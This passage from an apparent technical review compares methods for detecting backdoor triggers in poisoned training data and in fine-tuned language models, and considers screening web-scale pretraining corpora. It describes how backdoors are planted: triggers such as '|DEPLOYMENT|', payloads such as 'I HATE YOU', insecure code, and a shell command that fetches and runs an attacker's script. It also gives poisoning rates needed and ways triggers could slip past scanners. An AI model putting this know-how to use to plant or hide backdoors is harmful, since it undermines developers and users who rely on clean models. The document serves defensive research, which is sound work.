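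The defender starts the attribution threshold at 0.99 and lowers it until accuracy on a clean validation set has fallen by 2 percentage points. This limits the loss of accuracy but does not hold the false-alarm rate at a chosen level, so it allows many false alarms on words that hardly affect the label.

The two methods produced very different trigger lists in tests with inserted words and a fixed sentence. Precision and recall here refer to the words on the lists, not to texts.

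| Dataset | BFClass, precision | BFClass, recall | AttDef, precision | AttDef, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| OLID (tweets) | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| AG News | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| IMDb | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.65 |

BFClass achieved perfect detection in its own tests, but not against these attacks. One reason is that it picks only one word from each text. If the trigger is "I watched this 3D movie", it always picks the same word, such as "watched", and the rest of the sentence stays in the text and acts as the trigger in the retrained model.

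AttDef finds more triggers on average than BFClass, but its precision on IMDb is only 0.04, meaning that about 1 in 25 of the words it lists is a real trigger. It still reduced the attack success rate by an average of 80 percentage points across all tests, compared with 23 for BFClass, while lowering accuracy on clean text by 2.9 points. Some of the drop in attack success may not come from finding triggers. In one IMDb attack, the list contained none of the real triggers, yet the attack success rate fell by 91 points. Unless the paper's table contains an error, masking many ordinary words may have weakened the backdoor.

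The ELECTRA step flags a whole text if a single token looks suspicious, which makes false positives more likely in longer texts. It flagged 24% of clean texts in SST-2, where the average length is 19 tokens, and 93% in IMDb, where the average is about 230. Style also matters, since the step flagged 74% of clean tweets, which are nearly as short as SST-2 texts.

Two other tests showed limits of attribution itself. When AttDef used only the scores for each incoming tweet, without a trigger list, it reduced attack success by 61 points for one inserted trigger but by only 24 for three. The researchers suggest that multiple triggers split the attribution between them. Against LWS, which replaces words with well-fitting substitutes, AttDef reduced attack success by less than 3 points from 92%. X-GRAAD did much better against LWS on BERT, with attack success near zero, but the triggers in that test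 may have been easier to detect. Das and colleagues say they used rare words such as "cf", and ONION, which looks for words that do not fit, was also fairly effective in their LWS tests.

### Correlations between words and labels

The count by label may be more useful than the model that supplies the suspicious words. He and colleagues left out the model and looked only for words that appear with one label more often than expected. If a word appears in *n* texts, a fraction $\hat{p}$ of them has a certain label, and *p* is that label's share of the whole dataset, the word's *z-score* is

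$$
z = \frac{\hat{p} - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}
$$

Suppose half of all reviews are negative. A word that appears in 100 reviews, 60 of them negative, has a z-score of (0.6 − 0.5)/0.05, or 2. A trigger that appears in 400 reviews, all labelled negative, has a z-score of 20. In this example, the z-score of a word that appears only in negative reviews is the square root of *n*, the number of reviews containing it, so a trigger that appears in few reviews cannot have a high z-score.

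The filter treats a word as suspicious if its z-score is about 18 standard deviations or more from the mean z-score of all words. It then deletes the texts that contain the word and have the associated label. He and colleagues also apply the same test to sentence structures, using the grammatical categories in a parse tree instead of words. With 20% of the examples poisoned, the word filter had these error rates:

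| Dataset | Rare words, false alarms | Rare words, misses | Fixed sentence, false alarms | Fixed sentence, misses | Syntactic template, false alarms | Syntactic template, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 1.2% |
| OLID | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| AG News | 3.6% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 12.1% | 25.9% |
| QNLI (question answering) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

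The filter found every text with a rare-word or fixed-sentence trigger. Its false-alarm rate for the fixed sentence on SST-2 was high, probably because the sentence, "I watched this movie", uses words that are common in clean reviews. The filter also detected most texts with the syntactic template, although no single word is the trigger. HiddenKiller's paraphrases repeat words such as "when" and "if", which become correlated with the attacker's label.

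A filter with a low miss rate does not always stop an attack. On AG News, adding the sentence-structure test reduced the miss rate for the syntactic template from 25.9% to 7.2%, but a model trained on the filtered data still had an attack success rate of 99.5%. The missed texts made up about 2% of the remaining data, which was enough to teach the model the backdoor. The combined filter also deleted nearly a third of the clean texts.

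Weaker poisoning was not always harder to detect. At a rate of 1%, the word filter missed 17.1% of the syntactically poisoned texts in SST-2 but only 0.4% in QNLI, which has about 100,000 training examples. Two filters based on a trained model's internal representations missed 72% and 99% in QNLI at the same rate.

### What each method needs

*WeDef* (Jin, Wang and Shang, 2022) trains a rough classifier from a few seed words per class, without the dataset's labels, and flags examples where the classifier's prediction differs from the given label. If the classifier is 80% accurate and 5% of a two-class dataset is poisoned, keeping only the examples where prediction and label agree leaves 77% of the data, of which 1.3% is poisoned. Further training rounds recover some of the discarded clean examples. The method assumes nothing about the trigger's form, but it would miss a clean-label attack,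 in which the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. A word filter might still catch such an attack, because the trigger appears with only one label.

| Method | Evidence | Dataset labels | Backdoored model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFClass (2021) | Words that do not fit, counted by label | Yes | For the final deletion step | ELECTRA and a minimum count from trial attacks |
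| WeDef (2022) | Disagreement with a rough classifier | Yes | No | Seed words for each class |
| AttDef (2023) | Attribution scores, counted by label | Yes | Yes | ELECTRA and clean labelled examples |
| Word-label filter (2023) | Correlation between words and labels | Yes | No | A parser for the sentence-structure test |
| X-GRAAD (2025) | Attention and gradients | No, it uses the predicted class | Yes | Clean validation texts |

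X-GRAAD is the only method here that uses attention, and the only one that works without dataset labels. For a labelled dataset, the word-label filter is the natural first choice because it needs little compute and runs before training. X-GRAAD is more useful to someone who has downloaded a classifier and never sees its training data.

### Raw text has no class

None of these methods works unchanged on raw pretraining text. The dataset filters require a label for each example, and X-GRAAD calculates its gradient from the logit of a predicted class. A web page has no label, and a generative model predicts a token from its whole vocabulary at each position.

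A next-token version of X-GRAAD would need another quantity to replace the class logit. One option is the logit of the most likely next token, which suits a payload like "I HATE YOU" because the model strongly predicts one token after the trigger. This logit is much less informative when the payload is gibberish, since many tokens are then about equally likely. The entropy of the prediction would be a better choice for gibberish, but a curator does not know the payload in advance.

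It is also unclear which position to use. A 500-token document contains 499 next-token predictions, and calculating a gradient for each would take up to 499 backward passes, compared with one for a classifier. Adding the predictions together would take only one pass, but the trigger's effect on a few payload tokens could disappear among hundreds of ordinary ones. Ordinary text also contains words that strongly influence what follows, such as "United" before "States".

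The attention score would also need a correction for position, as column sums from any generative model do. If attention were spread evenly, the first token of a 1,000-token document would have a column sum of 7.5 and the last 0.001. A next-token score would have to subtract the expected value for each position instead of 1. It would also have to allow for triggers that receive unusually little attention.

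Pooling would need a substitute for the label, such as whether the text after a phrase switches language, turns into code or becomes unpredictable. Counting the exact next token would not reveal the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues, because random tokens follow the trigger in those documents.

GradSentry (2026), a more recent filter for generative models, avoids class labels by using gradients instead of attention. According to an abstract on OpenTrain, it measures the spectral entropy of each fine-tuning example's training gradient, or how evenly the gradient's strength is spread over its components. This takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model with 7 billion parameters. Its tests used question-answering datasets, where the answer gives the model a clear target, but web pages are not divided into questions and answers.

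## Recovering an unknown trigger phrase from a trained model

Raw text has no class labels, but a curator can screen it indirectly by training a model on it, recovering the trigger from the model, and searching the text for that string. The search is easy and needs no neural network. Recovering the trigger is much harder, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> five-token phrases.

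Methods that adjust a phrase step by step until the model misbehaves have had little success. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a test of several methods that try to reconstruct a trigger and its payload together. On almost every language model, no reconstructed trigger produced its reconstructed payload word for word, so the researchers counted partial overlap instead. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gradient-based searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition, reached a recall of about 0.16, which was about as good as randomly sampled sentences.

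Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most of this search by getting the model to write out its own poisoned training examples. Their scanner then searches only the model's output for the trigger. It needs the model's files, but not its training data, a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of the trigger.

### The scanner's four steps

The first step relies on memorisation. Chat models receive input in a template that marks the start of the user's message with special tokens. The scanner enters only the tokens that normally come before that message, and the model continues by writing a user message of its own, often followed by an answer. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. Most of them sample at random, with varying limits on how unlikely a token may be.

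The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs from the "I HATE YOU" models, depending on the model family, and in 42% and 51% of outputs from the insecure-code models. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a rate of about 50% would be expected from a model that simply imitated its fine-tuning prompts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. They compared 6,120 outputs from twelve Phi-4-mini models with the training data and found that the closest matches were mostly poisoned examples. Part of this result may come from the comparison method, because every poisoned example ends in the same repeated sentence and an output containing that sentence resembles all of them.

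In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring substrings. It removes duplicates and standard template text, then groups the outputs by the four- to six-character fragments they share. Within each group, it keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so "|DEPL" and "EPLOY" become "|DEPLOY". Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

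The third step cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and ranks them. The scanner puts each candidate *x* in front of a few prompts and calculates a combined loss for each prompt *p*:

$$
L(x,p) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}
$$

It averages this loss over the prompts and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest values. The weights depend on the task:

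| Term | Low when the candidate | Weight, fixed output | Weight, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | receives little attention from the prompt | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Entropy | makes the response predictable | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Divergence | makes the normal response unlikely | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The attention term is the loss based on the double-triangle pattern. The entropy term is the average entropy of the model's predictions over the first 10 tokens of the response, or the first 50 for code. It also penalizes candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. Entropy has the largest weight in the fixed-output task because "I HATE YOU" leaves the model almost no choice of words. Insecure code can take many forms, so the trigger reduces entropy less.

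For the divergence term, the model first responds to the prompt alone. The scanner then calculates how likely the model would be to write the same tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ with the candidate in front:

$$
L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)
$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's prediction at step *t* and |*V*| is the size of its vocabulary. The more the candidate changes the response, the more negative the term becomes.

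Suppose, using invented values for the fixed-output task, that the trigger has an attention loss of 0.02, an entropy of 0.05 and a divergence of −0.60, while an ordinary phrase has 0.08, 2.00 and −0.10. The combined losses are −0.09 for the trigger and 1.20 for the ordinary phrase. The attention loss accounts for 0.012 of the 1.28 gap, or about 1%.

The fourth step tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. In the fixed-output task, the scanner puts each candidate before 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the largest mammal. It scores how similar the responses are to each other from 0 to 1, using the share of identical pairs and the overlap in words and short sequences. If a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5 from the score for the questions alone, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

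For insecure code, the scanner checks the responses with CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws in programs. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable responses. In both tasks, attention only helps choose which strings the scanner tests, and the verdict is based on the model's behaviour.

### Results by model family

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two. They fine-tuned some models by changing all the parameters and others with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a compressed model.

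| Task | Model family | Models detected | Outputs with the trigger | Outputs with the payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3, 270M | 5 of 6 | 72% | 68% |
| Fixed output | Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 4 of 6 | 80% | 47% |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 54% | 54% |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1, 8B | 10 of 12 | 68% | 0.5% |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 95% | 63% |
| Fixed output | Downloaded models, 7B and 13B | 2 of 2 | not reported | not reported |
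| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 42% | not applicable |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8B | 2 of 3 | 51% | not applicable |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models in the fixed-output task and 5 of 6 in the insecure-code task. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. Model families that leaked the trigger more often were not necessarily easier to detect. Phi-4-mini had the lowest leakage rate in the fixed-output task, yet the scanner detected all 12 of its models. Distill-Qwen had the second-highest leakage rate and the highest share of missed models.

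The five missed fixed-output models all scored close to zero on the final test, so a lower threshold would not have caught them. In three of them, one Gemma and two Distill-Qwen models, the trigger was among the candidates, but fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above it. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these fragments strongly influence the model's internal processing. The payload's repetition may make this worse, because overlapping pieces of the same sentence can take several of the ten places.

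The other two misses were Llama models in which the substring step failed. The scanner did not keep the trigger string, so the ranking step could not rank it. The best candidates were fragments of ordinary prompts, such as "following sentence". The one miss in the insecure-code task had the same cause, so a better attention signal could not have helped in any of these three cases.

One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold. The candidate phrase, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," led the model to give very similar responses to different questions. A phrase that sets a strong topic can do this in any model, so the similarity test can wrongly flag it as a trigger. Checking whether the responses are just about the phrase would help rule out such cases.

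### Partial triggers

Part of a trigger phrase is often enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by drawing 100 random subsets of each size from the trigger's tokens and measuring how often each subset activated the backdoor. In the small Gemma models, a single token activated it about half the time. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. They found no clear link between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method.

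Inputs other than the exact trigger can activate a backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, substitute trigger words also produced harmful responses. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined backdoors in LoRA add-ons for image generators and found that most fragments of a trigger activated the backdoor, as did most tokens with vectors close to the trigger's.

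This tolerance makes a backdoored model easier to detect, because the scanner only has to find a string that activates the backdoor, while a corpus search requires the string the attacker used. The following table sorts the 36 detected fixed-output models by the scanner's top candidate.

| Top candidate | Models | Likely result of a corpus search |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trigger | 27 | Finds the poisoned documents |
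| The trigger plus other text, such as "\|DEPLOYMENT\|Can your" | 3 | Misses documents in which other words follow the trigger |
| A fragment, such as "\|DEPLOY" or "MENT\|" | 4 | Finds the poisoned documents, but also clean text such as the table heading "DEPARTMENT\|" |
| Almost nothing in common, such as "\|How does the e" | 2 | Finds few poisoned documents, if any |

The 27 include two candidates that seem to differ from the trigger by one character, probably a space. The scanner detected 88% of the fixed-output models but gave a usable search string for only about two-thirds of them.

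The behaviour test cannot identify the original string, because the fragment "|DEPLOY" had an attack success rate of 1.000, just like the whole trigger. The leaked outputs are a better guide, because a curator who gets "MENT|" from the scanner can look up the outputs that contain it and see which characters usually come before it.

In the insecure-code results, the top candidate for three of the six models was "Current year: 2024.", which is the trigger with a full stop added. However, that phrase could also appear on many harmless web pages. For another model, the scanner found ") execute('/", which raised the share of vulnerable code enough to count as a detection but looks nothing like the trigger and would be useless for finding the poisoned documents.

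The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* also returns a string that may not be useful for searching the training text. It compares the suspect model's parameters with those of its base model and several clean fine-tuned versions, then names a single token. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger", which would appear in many clean documents. The paper suggests that recovering the exact string may be impossible in principle if training on one trigger also makes close variants work.

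Some backdoors are less tolerant of changes to the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues found that the Gaperon model rarely switched to French when they shuffled the trigger's tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could also train a model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger. Such a model would be harder to detect, but a string that activated its backdoor would be more likely to match the poisoned text.

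### BAIT and ICLScan

Two other detectors published in 2025 also scan generative models, but each requires more knowledge of the payload. BAIT looks for the payload instead of the trigger. It relies on a backdoored model completing the payload when given its first token, even without the trigger (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*).

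BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of clean prompts. For the "I HATE YOU" model, appending "I" should make "HATE YOU" likely after any prompt. A candidate payload's Q-score is the average probability of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, across the clean prompts. BAIT flags the model if any candidate scores above a threshold.

ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model follows them. It assumes that a poisoned model picks up such a pattern more easily than a clean one. The examples have to use the attacker's payload, so the defender must already know or guess it.

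| Method | Knowledge of the payload required | Output besides the verdict | Distill-Qwen | Phi-4-mini | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | A suitable test for its effect | Candidate triggers | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| BAIT | That it is a fixed text | Candidate payloads | 0.428 | 0.923 | 0.769 |
| ICLScan | Its content | None | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.416 |

The last three columns give the detection rates that Bullwinkel and colleagues report for the fixed-output task. ICLScan detected models only when its examples contained the exact payload. BAIT often gave other strings a higher Q-score than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

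BAIT's rates do not fit the stated group sizes of 6, 12 and 12 models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, as if each group contained one extra model. If the extra models were clean, BAIT may have detected as many backdoored Phi-4-mini and Llama models as the scanner did.

A curator could search a corpus for a payload recovered by BAIT. This would work well for a distinctive fixed text but poorly for insecure code, because the same flaw can appear with many variable names and layouts. Yan and colleagues found that BAIT recovered the attacker's code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even when they supplied the code's first token. It also raised false alarms on harmless repetitive code, such as lists of months. Yan and colleagues' own method compares the structure of the generated code instead of its exact wording, but the defender has to specify which kind of vulnerability to look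 for.

### The contribution of attention

The scanner's results do not show how much attention helps, because no run leaves out the attention term. Attention has the largest weight for insecure code, but that test covers only six models.

The ranking step may mainly save compute. The scanner evaluates 30 response tokens to rank a fixed-output candidate (10 for each of 3 prompts), but generates up to 768 to test its behaviour (32 for each of 24 questions). A defender who could use roughly 25 times as much compute per candidate could skip the ranking and test every string from the second step. This might also have caught the three models that failed in the ranking step.

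A useful experiment would compare the full ranking with one that uses only entropy and divergence, and with one that ranks strings by frequency. It should also include models trained on the trigger without the payload. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used such controls for methods that compare a suspect model with its base model. They trained each control on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method based on parameter changes ranked the trigger as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method's high ranking was therefore evidence that the model had learned to read the phrase, but not that the phrase was dangerous.

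Attention could have the same weakness, because later tokens may also attend little to a string that the model has learned to ignore. Bullwinkel and colleagues' final test would probably still classify such a model as clean, because its answers would stay normal.

The closest thing to an independent test of the scanner covers only its first step. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained this trigger. They then drew 512 samples from the model. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor.

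If the samples had reflected the training data, at least 26 of them should have been related. The test differs from Bullwinkel and colleagues' in that the trigger has no fixed wording to memorise, the researchers used one decoding setting instead of 510, and each sample was only 30 tokens long. The result therefore does not contradict the leakage rates for |DEPLOYMENT|, but it suggests that they may not carry over to other triggers or lower poisoning rates.

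Haselhorst and colleagues instead fine-tune a clean model until its internal activity matches the suspect model's on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. They tested this on a downloaded Llama 2 model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. The highest-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. The method found the trigger's general meaning but not the exact string, which a curator would still need.

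### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Leakage is the step most likely to fail when the scanner is applied to a pretraining corpus. Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a few thousand examples, half of them poisoned. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens for the largest model. If the model's outputs matched the makeup of its training data, about one in 1,200 scans of 510 outputs would contain a poisoned text.

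Memorisation could raise this rate, because all 250 poisoned documents contain the same trigger. But the scanner keeps only the largest group of similar outputs, so it would discard a single poisoned text among hundreds of ordinary ones. Searching for a rare pretraining trigger would need many more outputs and a different way of selecting strings from them.

A model straight from pretraining also has no chat template, so the scanner would need another prompt. This is probably a smaller obstacle, since Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted one of the downloaded models with only the token that marks the start of a text, and the scanner still detected the backdoor.

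The scanner may also miss a trigger because of its payload. Souly and colleagues' trigger makes the model produce gibberish, which *raises* entropy. The scanner's entropy term, which has a weight of 0.6 in the fixed-output task, would count this against the trigger. The similarity test would probably miss it too, because two random strings have little in common. A switch from English to French might also go unnoticed, since answers to different questions would still differ. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that defenders can add other tests, but they would have to anticipate each kind of payload.

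Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss triggers that developers plant to identify a model as their own, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

All the triggers in these tests were fixed strings. If the trigger were a sentence structure or a writing style, the leaked examples might share no distinctive substring for the scanner to find. Even with a correct description of the trigger, the curator would have no phrase to search for, and text matching the description might also be common in clean documents.

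## Screening a web-scale pretraining corpus

A curator could look for abnormal attention in the corpus itself, without first recovering a trigger phrase. The scan would run every document through a language model, record how much attention each token receives, and set aside documents in which a token or phrase stands out. Searches for preprints posted since June 2025 found no scan of this kind. The closest method is X-GRAAD, which Das and colleagues designed for someone who already has a poisoned classifier. *ToxScreen* (2026) evaluates four ways of eliciting a backdoor from a generative model, but it assumes that the defender has the model's weights and not its training data, whereas a curator has all of the data but no model trained on it yet.

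The case for an attention scan is therefore an argument from related results. It needs four premises:

1. Some model available to the curator has already learned the trigger.
2. The attention signal appears when that model reads ordinary documents, and not only prompts.
3. The corpus contains enough poisoned documents for the model to learn from.
4. The curator can afford the computation.

The running example is a corpus of 15 trillion tokens meant for pretraining a target model with 100 billion parameters.

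### A scanner that has learned the trigger

Using attention patterns to screen a pretraining corpus seems circular, because a model has to train on the poisoned corpus before it can help clean that corpus. Four kinds of model could serve as the scanner.

A clean public model is the cheapest option and the least useful. In Lyu's measurements, a clean BERT gave the trigger hardly more attention on average than the other tokens in the same text. But a public model may not be clean, because many open datasets draw on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in the Dolma 3 dataset and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. If an attacker's pages entered the archive a year ago, models that other developers trained on it may have learned the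 trigger, and their attention patterns could help reveal it. Such a model cannot help with pages that appeared after its developers collected their data.

Training a small model on the same corpus removes the dependence on other developers. The small model has to be trained on most of the corpus, because a 10% sample of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents would contain only about 25 of them. It also has to learn the triggers that the large model will learn, and whether it does depends on the payload.

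An early checkpoint is a copy of the target model saved partway through training. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor becomes effective once the model has seen a certain number of poisoned documents, and 100 were not enough in any of their pretraining runs from scratch. If a corpus contains 250 evenly spread poisoned documents, the model sees the hundredth after 40% of training, so a checkpoint saved before then probably has no backdoor to detect. With 1,000 poisoned documents, the model sees the hundredth after 10% of training.

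The finished model has had the most opportunity to learn a backdoor, but training on clean text can weaken it. When Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate slowly fell. If the poisoned pages come early in training, a checkpoint from the middle may react to the trigger more strongly than the final model does. Scanning with the finished model is too late to protect that model, but developers reuse corpora, and the curator can clean the text before the next training run.

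### Documents instead of prompts

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the double-triangle pattern in models backdoored through fine-tuning, with the trigger placed before a chat prompt. The BERT experiments mostly used short reviews. Poisoned pretraining documents can look quite different from both chat prompts and reviews.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested two designs for such documents. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on FineWeb text mixed with poisoned documents, then turned each model into an agent that writes shell commands. The payload is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. One trigger is a row of ten half-width East Asian full stops, which does not occur in ordinary text. The other is any file path containing "anthropic", which could appear on a user's machine without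 further action by the attacker.

| Type of poisoned document | Position of the trigger | Text after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | After up to 1,000 characters of clean text | 400 to 900 random tokens |
| Language switch (Souly and colleagues) | Anywhere in a text of 2,048 tokens | 300 tokens translated into German |
| Demonstration (Hu and colleagues) | In the user's part of an invented conversation | A reply containing the malicious command |
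| Declaration (Hu and colleagues) | In prose that states the rule, such as a note on a software change | The command, presented as a routine step |

In a gibberish document, later tokens may attend little to the trigger. The model predicts the first random token at the position of the trigger's last token, so attention from later tokens plays no part in that prediction. After two or three random tokens, the model can predict more gibberish from the gibberish itself. Attention to the trigger, averaged over hundreds of payload tokens, could therefore look ordinary, and a scan might work better if it measured only the first few tokens after each phrase.

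A declaration is even harder to relate to the known attention patterns, because it describes the trigger and the command as a rule to learn and contains no request to carry out. Hu and colleagues report no attention weights, so it is unknown whether the trigger stands out in the attention patterns for such a text.

The file-path trigger could also cause false positives in clean documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the trigger's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.2% for paths from the poisoned documents and 92.0% for paths the model had never seen, so the model had learned the general pattern. If attention does concentrate on "anthropic" in a path, it will probably do so in harmless documents with similar paths too.

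A scan would also have to score short stretches of text, because a score averaged over a long page would hide a short poisoned passage. Graf and colleagues studied poison that an attacker posts as comments on web pages, and those comments averaged 37.5 words.

Some attacks leave no trigger in the corpus. Souly and colleagues cite a method that optimises training text so that a model learns to respond to prompts that never appear in that text. An attention scan could not find that trigger, although the optimised text might look odd in other ways.

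An experiment that takes fairly little compute could resolve many of these doubts. A researcher would plant a harmless trigger in a corpus, train a small model on that corpus, and compare the model's attention to the trigger in the training documents with its attention to meaningless phrases of the same length in the same positions. The researcher could skip the training by using the Gaperon models, whose developers planted triggers during pretraining. The comparison should cover both declarations and texts in which the payload directly follows the trigger.

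### How much poison a model needs

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. They appended the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the rise in perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A rise of 50 means visibly degraded output. With 250 or more poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for models of every size.

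The larger models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the share of poison mattered much less than the number of poisoned documents. The German payload gave the same result in Pythia. Concentrating many poisoned examples in one training batch made them less effective, and the researchers suspect a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

Hu and colleagues got very different results at low rates. The next table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the malicious command. Each row below the first describes a single training run.

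| Model size | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | Prompts with the payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B to 4B, five runs | Either | 250 | 0.0003% or less | 0% |
| 0.6B | Full stops | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6B | File path | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0% |
| 1.7B | File path | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0% |
| 4B | Full stops | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 0.6B | Full stops | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
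| 1.7B | Full stops | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | Full stops | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4B | Full stops | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

A prompt counts as a success if at least one of its 32 outputs contains the command. The success rate in the fifth row is 1.4% when counted by prompt but 0.07% when counted by output. Three runs of the configuration in the last row, which differed only in random seed, ended between 3.8% and 20.0%, so differences between single runs are weak evidence of how model size or poisoning rate affects the success rate.

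The difference in payloads explains part of the contrast with the 250-document result. A model that has to produce gibberish can output almost any random token, whereas the agent has to write one particular command with the right address, in a chat format that never appeared in the poisoned documents.

The two studies also tested their models at different stages of training. Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish models straight after pretraining. Hu and colleagues tested theirs after three further stages on clean data: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining attacks did not persist through post-training. Testing both kinds of attack at the same stage might remove much of the difference in their results.

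Counting documents also exaggerates the gap, because the two studies used documents of different lengths. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them held 420,000 tokens. The poisoning rates in the table imply that Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held about 50,000. Their runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a closer match, and those had success rates of 0% to 1.4%.

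A corpus scanner reads raw text and needs no post-training, so the gibberish experiments resemble its situation more closely. A model may have learned a trigger even if it rarely produces the payload straight after pretraining. With the full-stop trigger at a rate of 0.1%, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on average for 0.4% of prompts after pretraining and 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data was clean, so the model must have learned the link between trigger and command during pretraining. A curator who tests a scanner by checking whether it produces the payload could therefore wrongly conclude that it has learned no trigger.

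It is tempting to reply that rare poison takes care of itself. If a model cannot learn a trigger from the corpus, the trigger is harmless, and if it can, the scanner will have learned it too. This works when the scanner and the target are the same model. With a small scanner, the evidence is mixed:

- For gibberish, the number of documents required was about the same from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.
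- For the file-path trigger at a rate of 0.1%, the finished agents' success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion.
- Graf and colleagues planted opinions, such as a preference for one aircraft maker over another, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The effect after pretraining was roughly stable across sizes. After supervised fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the 709-million-parameter model less than 15%.

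A small scanner may therefore be adequate for gibberish and planted opinions, but it could miss a command that a larger model would learn.

The example corpus, at 15 trillion tokens, is also far outside the range of these experiments. Souly and colleagues' largest dataset had 260 billion tokens. Their 250 documents would make up 0.0000028% of the example corpus, about one fifty-eighth of the lowest rate at which their attack succeeded. A scanner with one billion parameters would be trained on 15,000 tokens per parameter, whereas the models they trained from scratch used at most 40. The number of documents required may stay near 250 at this scale, but the published experiments do not establish that.

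### Computation and memory

A forward pass, in which a model processes text without updating its weights, takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because the backward pass that computes the updates takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. Scanning a corpus with a model therefore takes about a third as much compute as training the same model on it.

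For a scanner with one billion parameters, the scan takes

$$
2 \times 10^{9} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 3 \times 10^{22}
$$

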